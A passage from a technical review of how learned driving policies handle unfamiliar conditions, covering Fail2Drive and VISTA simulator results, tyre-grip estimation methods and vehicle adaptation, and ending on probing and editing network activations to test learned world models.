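| What the new route required | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as normal | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Steering round something unfamiliar | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Behaviour absent from training | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

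The braking scenarios included animals in place of pedestrians, defaced stop signs, and a car ahead that brakes with its lights off. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ coped better with deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs as people do, than with pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo's stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but this overstates the problem because SimLingo still recognised the signs and stopped. It stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

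Steering was much harder. When Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the lane with objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles, the four drivers scored between 11 and 23. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network did not mark it as an object. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar graphics style probably doesn't explain the low scores.

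The worst results came when the right response was to stop and wait. In one class of scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road for 60 seconds. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score and TransFuser++, which did best, lost 26.7%. In another class, a wall stood across the road, and in four cases out of five it had a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four drivers' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo sometimes planned its path along the road in the picture, and detected a car there. TransFuser++ also failed, although it uses a laser scanner, which can detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

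SimLingo, which combines driving with a language model, also did badly when driving behind people walking along the road. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its written explanations often mentioned a car or a cyclist that was not there.

The pairs for these last three scenarios are less informative than the rest because the matching route is an empty road. They show that the drivers cannot handle a blocked road, but not that an unfamiliar blockage is worse than a familiar one, since the drivers had trained only with obstacles that a car could get past.

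### Roadworks without the usual signs

The roadworks scenarios give a cleaner comparison, because both routes in a pair contain roadworks. In CARLA's standard version, a large warning sign and cones mark an obstruction that the car must go round. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed or replaced parts of this layout.

Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 scored a perfect 100 on the standard layout, but 0 when the cones were gone and only the large sign remained.

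PlanT's result is better evidence of the cause than TransFuser++'s. TransFuser++ was already failing at most ordinary roadworks, and it may not have detected what was left of the site. The simulator gave PlanT the obstruction's exact position, so its failure must have come from what it had learned to do with that information.

PlanT also made the opposite mistake, swerving for roadworks that were not in its path and for a single mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA's roadworks would have a cone. So its lane changes corresponded more closely to the usual arrangement of objects than to whether its path was blocked. The earlier test with cones on the verge would expose this failure.

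Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the drivers do not reason directly about where there is space to drive. That fits PlanT well but SimLingo less well, since SimLingo kept about three quarters of its score without the sign. SimLingo, which has only a camera, lost much less than TransFuser++, so they also suggest that TransFuser++ had learned to rely on the pattern that standard roadworks make in lidar data. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

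These results come from small samples. A hundred pairs across 17 classes is about six pairs per class, and the roadworks class has several variants, so a fall from 100 to 0 may come from one or two routes driven three times each.

The study also included a rule-based driver, PDMLite-F2D, whose success rate fell only slightly, from 97.0% to 95.3%. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, and the driver gets true object positions from the simulator. Its score is therefore useful mainly as proof that the routes are passable, not as evidence that hand-written rules work better.

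### Changing one, two or three conditions

Mallak and Maalouf asked a broader question about the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users: which of these matters most, and what happens when several change together? Their simulator, VISTA, builds its views from recorded drives. A policy succeeded if it kept going for 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, without a failure that ended the run. These are some of the average losses in success, compared with the conditions each policy trained in:

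| Change from training | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Country to town | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Country to town, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

The losses from separate changes do not combine in a simple way. Moving to town and driving at night together reduced performance slightly less than either change alone, whereas two independent losses of 31% would combine to about 52%. Changing both season and time of day, however, could reduce performance far more than the separate losses suggest.

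Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes up for some of the darkness in town, but their detailed results for one policy make it more likely that the daytime town recordings were harder. That policy, trained on country roads by day, succeeded on 60.6% of town drives by day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in daytime rain. Darkness and rain are unlikely to make town driving so much easier. The roads may have differed instead, because a night scene in VISTA has to come from a recording made at night, probably on a different stretch of road. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by keeping the road the same within each pair.

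The same doubt applies to the largest loss, 84.6% from autumn to spring. The autumn policy that the paper describes had learned from a single recorded drive, so the loss may be due more to that drive than to the change of season.

### What made policies more robust

The largest gain came from pretrained visual features, which a policy gets from a network already trained on a huge collection of general images instead of learning them from driving data alone. Averaged over all the unfamiliar conditions, the best policy without such features succeeded on 57.2% of drives. The same type of policy reached 84.0% with features from the network DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. When three conditions changed at once, all three versions stayed above 85%, while the policy without pretrained features fell to 49%.

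BLIP-2 is too slow to use in a car as it stands. It took about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about 35 m. DINO needed about 40 milliseconds.

Training in winter seemed to help even more, but the winter and summer policies faced different tests. With one condition changed, a policy trained on snowy winter roads succeeded on 98% of drives, against 65% for one trained in summer on the same number of recordings. Only one of the 16 sets of conditions in the paper's most detailed table differs from snowy winter driving in a single respect. It replaces cars with animals, which is usually a mild change. The summer policy's single-change tests include driving at night and driving in town. Over all unfamiliar conditions, the summer policy did slightly better, with a success rate of 52.4% against 50.9%.

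More data also helped less than the paper's 11.8-point gain suggests. The paper reports that gain from increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14, but the 5 were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

Varied training data helped with some weak points but lowered success elsewhere. Adding country roads at night to the training data of the policy with BLIP-2 features raised its success in town by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the new data contained neither towns nor extra daylight. Success in its original conditions fell by only 1.7 points. When the training data also included town driving, success on snowy roads fell from 99.1% to 94.1%.

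Seeing more of the past made policies worse. In unfamiliar conditions, a policy that received the last 16 frames averaged 49.2%, 8 points below the same type of policy with only the current frame. This is surprising because memory would help in a case like the child behind the van.

Even in the conditions it had trained on, the 16-frame policy succeeded on only 61% of drives, compared with 100% for the single-frame policy, so its weakness was not specific to new conditions. The copycat problem may be the reason, or the policy may just have been harder to train. Mallak and Maalouf did not run a test that would distinguish these explanations, such as altering the old frames while keeping the current one.

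### Snow that changes only the picture

Mallak and Maalouf's five factors do not include grip. They mention in their introduction that new conditions can alter a car's dynamics, but they explain the losses in rain only by what the camera sees. Their results also suggest that the simulated snow did not make the tyres slide. A policy trained only on dry summer roads scored 99.1% on snowy winter ones, and it would probably have failed more than one drive in a hundred if the tyres had been sliding.

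The apparent benefit of winter training is therefore limited to recognising white roads, since these scenes don't train a policy to stop on slippery ones.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also uses snow, adding it artificially to recorded camera images to test a method for adjusting driving agents during use. Before any adjustment, heavy snow nearly doubled the average error in DiffusionDrive's planned positions, from 0.57 to 1.03 m. The recorded car had driven without that snow.

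*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports that CARLA's physics includes wheel friction, so testers could build matched pairs that differ only in grip. None of Fail2Drive's 17 new classes includes such pairs.

### From Boston to Singapore

Road layouts and driving habits vary between cities, and sometimes so does the side of the road people drive on. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate the driving in 3,200 short recordings from Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of nine-second episodes, compared with 55% for the same kind of planner trained on 3,200 Singapore recordings.

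Moving to a new city therefore accounted for only about 13 points of the 58% failure rate. Most of the failures would probably have happened without the move, because 3,200 short recordings are too few to clone a good planner from.

Few of the failures were crashes with other cars. The planner left the road in 36% of all episodes and ran out of time in about 20%. It received the map and the positions of nearby vehicles rather than camera images, so misread images were not the cause. In the reverse test, where the planner was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, Wang and colleagues show a case in which cars kept to the left and met oncoming traffic head-on. An empty two-lane road can look the same in both cities even though the correct side differs, so the correct response changes between cities, not only what the planner observes.

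Open-loop results for the same move look much milder. In *RoCA* (2025), a driver called SparseDrive was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. Its planned paths were 0.54 m from the recorded ones on average, and only 0.114% of them led to a collision. The figures cannot be compared directly because the drivers are different, but an open-loop test also gives a planner no chance to drift off the road.

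A new city may be hard for a learned driver partly because the driver has never seen those particular streets, even if they resemble streets it has seen. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two drivers. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other three cities. Earlier researchers ran the same test on another driver and found no loss, but their benchmark partly redraws its scenes from new viewpoints. Poh and colleagues reply that their test uses the original recordings, where remembering a street is more likely to help. They leave open whether the loss would also appear in redrawn scenes.

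### Newer and larger driving models

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives results for newer drivers on the Fail2Drive routes. BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0% of the ordinary routes and 75.0% of the changed ones, and TFv6 on 93.3% and 70.7%. The newer drivers are much better overall than the original seven, but across five of them, the average relative drop in success from ordinary to changed routes works out at about 22%, almost exactly what it was for the original seven.

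Language models have not closed the gap either. SimLingo lost 30.6% of its success rate on the changed routes, more than any other driver that uses sensors. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoMoT, a more recent driver with a vision-language model, averaged 64.0% over both halves of Fail2Drive. BridgeDrive, which has no language model, averaged 85.0%.

This finding is probably compatible with Mallak and Maalouf's large gains from pretraining, although the two seem to conflict. Pretraining on general images helps a policy recognise an ordinary road in strange light. SimLingo did fairly well at the comparable task in Fail2Drive, braking for things that looked unusual. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to do something new, such as waiting at a blocked road, which general images don't teach.

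NavSafe-∞ is a newer benchmark of 280 dangerous events in 28 categories, which its developers took from real driving logs and rebuilt in a photorealistic simulator. In *AutoAgent0*'s tests, the vision-language driver AutoVLA got through 29.5% of them, and DrivoR, the best driver without extra safety software, got through 50.7%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports 29.4% for another recent driver, ReCogDrive-IL. These results are poor, but the events have no matched ordinary versions, so it is unclear how much of the failure is because the events are rare and how much is because they are hard for any driver.

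*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) also tested four general-purpose AI models in a real car, a Toyota Corolla that they steered round cones in a car park at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. The car could keep moving while a model was generating an answer, so slow answers counted against the model as well as wrong ones.

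### How far simulator results carry over

Simulators are good at isolating a cause because researchers can remove one sign, rerun the same traffic and let the car crash. They couldn't do this on a busy real road. The PlanT result is convincing because the simulator allowed this test and also ruled out perception errors as an explanation.

The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret for cars on the road. The drivers in Fail2Drive are research models, and those with the sharpest failures learned about roadworks from CARLA's small set of layouts. If every site in training has the same sign, training does little to make a network learn anything else about roadworks. A company with recordings of thousands of real sites would have far more varied data. Its cars might still rely on spurious cues, but perhaps not on one sign.

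Simulated worlds can also be too easy. *Driving on Memory* (2026) used HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark, to test a driver that received no camera images. It scored 32.2%, against 36.4% for a similar driver with cameras. Because cameras added only about four points, the benchmark reveals little about how well a driver sees. The drives are also short, and a seven-second run leaves little time for small errors to build up, or for a car to brake, detect that it is sliding and adjust.

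A benchmark of unseen conditions also becomes less useful as developers use it to improve their systems. Huang and colleagues added hand-built driving skills to AutoMoT and reached 82% success on Fail2Drive before using any of its routes for development. After they revised the skills using some of those routes, success rose to 89%. Only the 82% figure measures performance in scenarios the developers had not prepared for.

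Gerstenecker and colleagues restrict their claims to simulation. They write that robustness in CARLA is "not sufficient for real-world robustness", but argue that it is "a necessary prerequisite". The first claim is surely right. The second is reasonable for drivers trained in CARLA, because unfamiliar graphics can't explain why they fail there when a sign disappears. It is doubtful for a driver trained on real roads, which could fail in CARLA merely because the graphics are unfamiliar, and still stop for a real wall.

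## Experiments on changed grip and hidden road users

The simulator tests changed what a driver saw or which way it had to go, but not the tyres' grip. Vehicle-control engineers have changed grip by taping tyres, driving on ice or lowering the friction coefficient (μ) in a simulation. Most of their experiments test a model that predicts or estimates a car's motion, rather than a complete driving policy. This makes it easier to find out what a network has learned about grip, but harder to tell how much that knowledge would improve driving in town.

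### A model car with taped tyres

Wegrzynowski and colleagues drove a 4.5 kg model car by remote control for 52 minutes and recorded its true movement with a motion-capture system. They used two ordinary sets of tyres, with friction coefficients (μ) of about 0.65 and 0.58, and two sets covered in tape, with μ of about 0.43 and 0.45. In the most extreme 1% or so of the recordings, the rear tyres pointed more than 40° away from their direction of travel.

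The task was to estimate the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn from cheap on-board sensors. Most methods used a Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. The filter first uses a model of the car's dynamics to predict how the car will be moving a moment later. It then compares the sensor readings that this motion would produce with the actual readings, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. The size of the adjustment depends on how noisy the model and the sensors are.

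Wegrzynowski and colleagues tried several dynamics models in the filter. Let x be the car's motion and u the steering and motor commands. A black-box network learns the whole rule for how x changes, dx/dt = f(x, u). A hybrid model uses Newton's laws for the body of the car and a network only for the tyre forces. For small steering angles, its equation for the sideways speed vᵧ is

dvᵧ/dt = (F_front + F_rear)/m − vₓr

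where vₓ is the forward speed, r the rate of turn, m the mass, and F_front and F_rear the sideways forces on the two axles. In the simpler hybrid, these forces are the output of a network N:

F = N(x, u)

The other hybrid multiplies that output by the friction coefficient:

F = μ · N(x, u)

The filter estimates μ along with the car's motion, leaving μ unchanged in the prediction step and adjusting it if needed in the correction step. Suppose the current estimate is 0.6 and the model predicts a sideways acceleration of 5.4 m/s², but the sensor measures 3.9 m/s². If the estimated speeds are right, μ must be 0.6 × 3.9/5.4, or about 0.43. The filter moves its estimate only part of the way toward 0.43 at each step, because a wrong speed estimate could also explain the mismatch.

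All the models learned from about seven minutes of driving on the grippiest tyres, so the test on taped tyres, with a third less grip, was well outside the training range. The errors below combine the two speeds and the rate of turn, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Model | Mean error, training tyre | Mean error, taped tyre | Mean squared error, training tyre | Mean squared error, taped tyre |
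|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with a standard tyre formula | 0.146 | 0.255 | 0.065 | 0.489 |
| Black-box network in a Kalman filter | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Recurrent network without a filter | 0.052 | 0.181 | 0.008 | 0.097 |
| Hybrid without μ | 0.056 | unstable | 0.009 | unstable |
| Hybrid with μ | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

The black-box network was the most accurate on the tyres it had trained on. On the taped tyres, the hybrid with μ had about a third of the black-box network's squared error, and a little over a quarter of the squared error of the recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past readings. The gap in mean error was smaller, because squaring gives large misses more weight. The paper's text describes a three- to fourfold advantage in mean error, but its table supports that only for squared error.

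The comparison between the two hybrids is the most informative. They differ only in whether one equation includes the factor μ, and their errors on the training tyres were so similar that a developer would have had little reason to prefer either. On the taped tyres, the version without μ became unstable, so Newton's laws alone were not enough. The successful model also had a variable for grip, the property that had changed, in the equation where grip acts. Taping the tyres is an intervention on grip that leaves the car's mass and length unchanged, and this hybrid can represent it by changing only μ.

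Wegrzynowski and colleagues did not test a black-box network that had its own adjustable number, such as a factor that scales its whole output, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having something to adjust from the benefit of putting it in the right place. The hybrid's formula is also approximate. It reduces the tyre force by the same fraction at every level of slip, but in the field trials that Acosta and colleagues describe, the force at low slip hardly depended on the pavement's maximum friction. The formula should work best when the tyres are sliding, and the recordings include a variety of hard slides.

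The experiment tested only estimation. A person steered throughout, and no controller used the estimates. A controller with a more accurate estimate of the car's sideways speed would probably handle a slide better, but how much better is unclear.

### Networks that infer grip from recent motion

The black-box networks were trained on only one level of grip, so they could not learn what a change in grip looks like. Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford University, working with a full-size Volkswagen, trained a network on more than one level. According to Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019), they used recordings from a Californian racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle, plus 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics.

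The network's input was a short history of the car's motion and commands, and did not include a value for μ. This history contains evidence about grip when the tyres are near their limit. The same steering at the same speed then turns a car less on ice, so a network that has learned from both surfaces can respond differently to each. Cosmos' *Neural networks stop autonomous cars spinning out* quotes the researchers as saying that the network made appropriate predictions for either surface "without the need for explicit road friction estimation".

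On the dry racetrack, the car drove about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller. The low-grip comparison was in simulation, where the network did better than the physics model on both kinds of surface and best when the two were mixed.

Part of the network's advantage arose because the physics model had to use one set of parameters for both surfaces. Spielberg (2022), in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, notes that the physics model did worst on the combined data because fitting it to both surfaces averaged its parameters. If the two surfaces had μ of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, a model with the average value of 0.5 would predict a braking distance of 23 m from 15 m/s, when the true distances are 14 and 57 m. The network, unlike the physics model, could change its predictions with the surface. A fairer comparison is with a physics model tuned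 separately to each surface, and Spielberg's 2021 dissertation, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, reports that a network-based controller did at least as well as one using such a model.

Spielberg's "ultimate generalization test" was racing on ice at higher speeds, with more varied friction and bends. The network-based controller kept within 20 cm, but the training data already included ice. The researchers told Stanford News that their network does not perform well outside the conditions it has experienced. According to the dissertation, the network predicts with complete certainty even when it has no training data for the situation, so a controller relying on it gets no warning. Spielberg's remedy was to train a network to estimate the uncertainty as well, so that the controller could avoid manoeuvres whose outcome was hard to predict.

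*Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) went a little further by testing a similar network at friction values absent from its training data, where its predictions remained accurate. However, a value can be absent from the training data and still lie within the training range. For example, a network trained at μ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6 only has to interpolate to make predictions at 0.5.

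The same idea works for policies as well as predictors. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation. Its base policy received a compressed description of the current conditions, which a simulator can supply but a real robot cannot observe. A second network, the adaptation module, learned to infer this description from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot then walked over slippery, rocky and soft ground without further training.

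Kumar and colleagues showed that a policy can act on an inferred latent variable outside the simulator. Their result is weaker evidence of extrapolation, because they varied the simulated terrain to cover what the robot would meet. Walking is also more forgiving than driving in one respect. A robot whose foot slips can adjust its next step, but a car that detects ice only halfway round a bend may already be going too fast to stay on the road.

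### Reversing a lorry on snow

*High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a simulated lorry. Reversing with a trailer is unstable, so errors in the model quickly affect the driving. At each step, the controller tries 500 random variations on its planned steering and pedal commands and uses a model to predict where each would lead over the next few seconds. It then averages the variations, giving the most weight to the best. One version used a learned model that receives the last four observations and commands, which cover about a fifth of a second. Another used a physics model with a fixed μ.

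The training roads were flat, and each had uniform grip, with μ between 0.2 and 1.0. The test roads had patches of snow, slopes or both. The snow's μ was probably inside the training range, but a change of grip partway along a road was new, and so were the slopes. Both versions completed every forward run. The table shows how many of the 18 reverse runs each version completed.

| Model in the controller | Asphalt | Snow patches | Slopes | Snow and slopes |
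|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 18 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Physics | 11 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

The learned model failed no runs on snow alone, two on slopes alone, and eight on snowy slopes. This looks like the problem described earlier, in which a policy can handle ice and a short view separately but has never had to handle both at once. But the physics model also did worst on snowy slopes, and all eight of the learned model's failures there were stalls. A lorry reversing up a snowy hill may lack the grip to move, no matter how good its controller is.

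Chen and colleagues also gave the physics model the true friction values, which reduced its position error in four of eight test segments and increased it in the other four. Having the right variable helps much less if the mechanism that uses it is wrong, and this physics model was poor even without snow. Driving forwards on plain asphalt, it got the angle between lorry and trailer wrong by about 93° over five seconds, against 2° for the learned model. The correct μ could not fix that error. Estimating μ helped far more in the model-car experiment because a network had already learned accurate tyre forces on one set of tyres, and μ only had to rescale them.

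A longer history of observations also seemed to help. On a separate stretch of snowy slopes, a model given one observation completed none of its six runs. A model given four completed all three reverse runs but no forward ones, and a model given eight completed all six runs. But the one-observation model had trained with fixed friction and the other two with mixed friction, so its failures may come from the training data rather than the short history.

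### When recent motion reveals too little

*Data-driven predictive control*, which uses no trained network, shows more clearly when a short history is enough. A computer stores recordings of past driving and looks for a weighted combination of them whose opening section matches the car's last few moments. The rest of the combination is the prediction. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) examines what happens when the recordings were made at a different level of grip from the one the car now has.

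Researchers recorded about 17 minutes of simulated driving at each of two friction levels, μ = 0.5 and μ = 1.1. Using only recordings from the wrong surface made the prediction error 2.2 to 3.4 times as large as using recordings from the right one. Pooling both sets, without labelling them by surface, kept the error within 1.5 times that of the matching recordings. In simulation, the pooled version strayed 13.7 cm from the racing line, compared with 13.3 cm for a controller with a detailed physics model. Tests with small-scale cars on two sets of tyres gave similar results, with the pooled version's deviation within 0.2 cm of that of the version using only matching recordings.

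Pooling works because the method penalises large weights, and recordings from the wrong surface usually need large weights to reproduce the car's recent motion. Recordings from the right surface therefore tend to dominate. On a straight road, the car moves in nearly the same way on either surface, so mixing the recordings does no harm. Pooling is difficult when the car's recent motion looks the same on both surfaces but its later motion differs, which Beerwerth and colleagues expect at the start of a manoeuvre and just after the grip changes.

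The snowy bend is such a case. A car cruising on a straight road uses little of its tyres' grip, so its last second of motion would look much the same at μ = 0.2 as at μ = 0.8. The grip must be estimated before the car turns, and even a good dynamics model cannot extract information that the history does not contain. This probably limits every method in this group, however much training data it has. Both levels of grip were in the recordings, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform at a third.

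### Measuring grip before it matters

A car could get around this problem by using estimates of μ from another car's drive. Ojala's FrictionMap method estimates μ at each point along a route after the drive has finished. It calculates μ from the forces only at moments when the tyres slipped enough to reveal the limit of their grip, then interpolates between those moments. In a simulated drive with abrupt changes of surface, its average error was 0.050, about half that of the best real-time method. Under the earlier stopping rule, if μ is 0.2 and the clear view is 20 m, a car that estimates μ as 0.25 would stop about 4 m beyond that view, compared with nearly 8 m if it estimates 0.3.

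A following car could use the map to look up the grip of a bend before reaching it. However, the map depends on how the first car was driven. Ojala had the simulated car brake and steer hard, and ordinary driving would leave long gaps in the map. The map also records how the first car's tyres gripped at the time, so it could mislead a second car that has different tyres or arrives after the road has frozen.

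Oeltjen and colleagues estimate μ without training data. Their tenth-scale car compares its commanded motion with its measured motion. When the two diverge, the tyres have begun to slip, and the acceleration at that moment gives μ. The estimates closely matched direct measurements on two surfaces. Because the method uses no training data, it avoids the problem of surfaces outside the training range, but the car has to reach the limit of its grip to measure μ.

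The third option is to test the road deliberately. Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, simulated a Jaguar on dry, wet and snowy roads. When the estimator used only data from a driver's normal pedal use, it could determine how much grip the car was currently using but not the maximum available, and its uncertainty about the maximum never narrowed. Their system therefore applies extra driving or braking torque at individual wheels, pushing the tyres towards their limit while the car as a whole still does what the driver asked. These small interventions let it identify the surface "whenever possible". A signal from the rain sensor also prompts the estimator to refresh its estimates, which is sensible because rain causes grip to change.

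Some recent controllers keep learning as they drive, so their training range grows to include the new conditions. Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) describes a production car that could start and control a drift even after changes to the vehicle had made its original model inaccurate. In *SPLIT*, Li, Huang and Li (2026) assume that a car's mass and dimensions stay fixed while its tyre forces vary, and correct only the forces. The model-car hybrid separates stable from changing mechanisms in the same way. With this correction, a real test vehicle cut its lap time from 60.1 to 55.7 seconds over ten laps. All the real driving was on one cement surface, so the gain came from correcting an inaccurate tyre model. The experiment did not test how quickly the method would adapt to ice.

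### Telling a policy about an unfamiliar vehicle

Complete driving policies also depend on the physics of the vehicle they trained in. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) took a version of TransFuser++ trained to drive one saloon car in the CARLA simulator and tested it on 27 other vehicles. Its driving score fell from 80 on the original car to an average of 19 on the others, although the roads and traffic were of the same kind.

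They then kept the part of the network that interprets the scene and added a module that receives the vehicle's properties, including its size, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, engine torque and gears. After training on the 27 vehicles, the new policy averaged 78 on them and 63 on 31 vehicles it had never driven. The original policy averaged 29 on those 31, higher than its average on the 27, so the unseen vehicles may have been slightly easier to drive. If so, the fall from 78 to 63 understates how much unfamiliarity hurt the new policy's performance.

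Supplying the right variables did not achieve this by itself. Oh and Park adapted two methods from robotics, gave them the same vehicle properties as inputs and trained them on the same vehicles. On unseen vehicles they scored 24 and 23, worse than the original policy, which received no information about the vehicle. In a separate test on one set of routes, feeding the raw properties into the policy scored 32, compared with 82 for the full design. The policy has to learn from examples how each property should change its driving, and most of the designs did not learn this well.

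This may also explain why MVAdapt struggled with extreme vehicles. Many of the unseen vehicles were random variations within realistic limits, so they were probably inside or close to the range of the training set. MVAdapt scored 30 with a very large lorry that Oh and Park had deliberately left out of training. It finished every route but committed many traffic offences. Training on a further 37,000 frames of driving that lorry, about 3% of the original amount, raised the score to 62. In the model-car hybrid, by contrast, an equation fixed in advance how μ affects the forces, so the model had some basis for predicting motion at a value of μ it had not been trained on.

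MVAdapt doesn't receive information about tyre grip, so the results don't show how the policy would drive on ice. The same design could accept an estimate of μ as an additional input.

### Why hidden road users are harder to infer

Grip is hidden, but it affects the car's motion whenever the car accelerates, brakes or turns, whereas a child behind a parked van has no effect on the car until she steps out. The reversing lorry could cope with snow using only the last fifth of a second of speeds and steering angles, but those measurements contain no information about the child. A policy can allow for her only by remembering that she walked behind the van or by accounting for the possibility that somebody might be there.

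Remembering a child who has gone behind a van takes a much longer history than the grip experiments used. Mallak and Maalouf found that a policy with 16 past frames drove worse than one with only the current frame, but their simulator ran at about 30 steps a second, so those frames covered roughly half a second. If the child went behind the van three seconds ago, she is in none of them. The result is evidence that a short history can harm a cloned policy, but it is not evidence about whether memory helps with hidden people.

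DiffusionDrive had largely memorised the streets, but memorising them does not solve the problem either. It can supply the position of a hidden kerb, because kerbs don't move, but not the position of a hidden child.

The planner that Nyberg and colleagues tested on the approach to a blind crest allowed for unseen vehicles. Like the hybrid with μ, it benefited from a mechanism its designers had built in, here a rule for where a hidden vehicle could be. The experiment is good evidence that such a rule is useful, but not that a cloned policy would learn it from recordings, where most blind crests have no vehicle behind them.

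That simulation kept μ at about 0.5. Varying grip in the same scene would expose a problem that neither kind of experiment reveals alone. Suppose the car approaches at 14 m/s, has 40 m in which to slow down, and will see only 15 m ahead at the crest. If it assumes a μ of 0.5, it needs to slow to 11.3 m/s, which takes gentle braking of about 0.85 m/s². If μ is really 0.2, the tyres can still provide 1.96 m/s², so they don't slip and the car gets no sign that its assumption is wrong. At the crest, it then needs about 35 m to stop but can see only 15 m.

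If the car had known the true value of μ, it would have slowed to 7.3 m/s, braking at about 1.8 m/s² and using nine-tenths of the available grip. Because its estimate of μ is wrong, it brakes too gently to reveal the error. Braking briefly at 2.5 m/s² before the crest would make the tyres slide if μ were 0.2 but not if it were 0.5, and the car would still have room to respond to the result.

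## Tests of what trained networks have learned about the world

Spielberg's network predicted a car's motion on ice and on dry asphalt without receiving a friction coefficient. It may have inferred grip from the car's recent motion and used that to make its predictions, or it may have stored separate patterns for the two surfaces. Its errors on those surfaces cannot show which it did, but the difference would matter on an unfamiliar surface such as wet leaves.

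Researchers have tried to find out what trained networks have learned about the world by looking inside them and by testing them on altered versions of it. They have mostly studied board games, taxi routes, planets and short videos, where they know the true structure and can check the network against it. The results are evidence about what such training tends to produce, but only indirect evidence about any car.

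### Probes, edits and altered worlds

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then into an output. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some variable from the activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe for grip computes

μ̂ = w · h + b

The researchers fit w and b on examples where they know the grip, then test the probe on new examples. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about grip.

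A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. For example, a driving network might have two activations, h₁, which tracks grip, and h₂, which tracks how white the road looks, and choose a speed of 20 − 10h₂ metres per second. A probe can read grip perfectly from h₁, but the speed depends only on whiteness. Something like this could easily happen in a real network, because camera images contain a lot of information and much of it remains in the activations whether or not later layers use it.

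Researchers can test for use by editing the activations while the network runs:

h ← h + αu

Here u is the direction in the activations that represents the variable, and α sets the size of the change. In the imaginary network, raising h₁ does not change the speed, which shows that the probe's result is irrelevant to the driving. An edit intervenes on the network rather than on the road. A large edit can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so careful studies also include edits that should have no particular effect, such as random ones.

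The remaining method is to alter the world, or the network's input, and check whether the predictions change correctly. This requires no access to the activations and comes closest to measuring what a passenger cares about. But a wrong prediction does not show which part of the network failed.

The best-known success for probes and edits is the Othello network mentioned earlier, from *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), whose predicted moves followed edits to its internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that probes gave different results depending on whether they classified discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable. For example,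 a driving network might encode stopping distance rather than μ.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task much closer to roadworks, giving directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as north or south-west. The networks never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

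The first of three training sets contained shortest routes. The second contained routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, which wander on their way to the destination.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every move they ranked first was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations.

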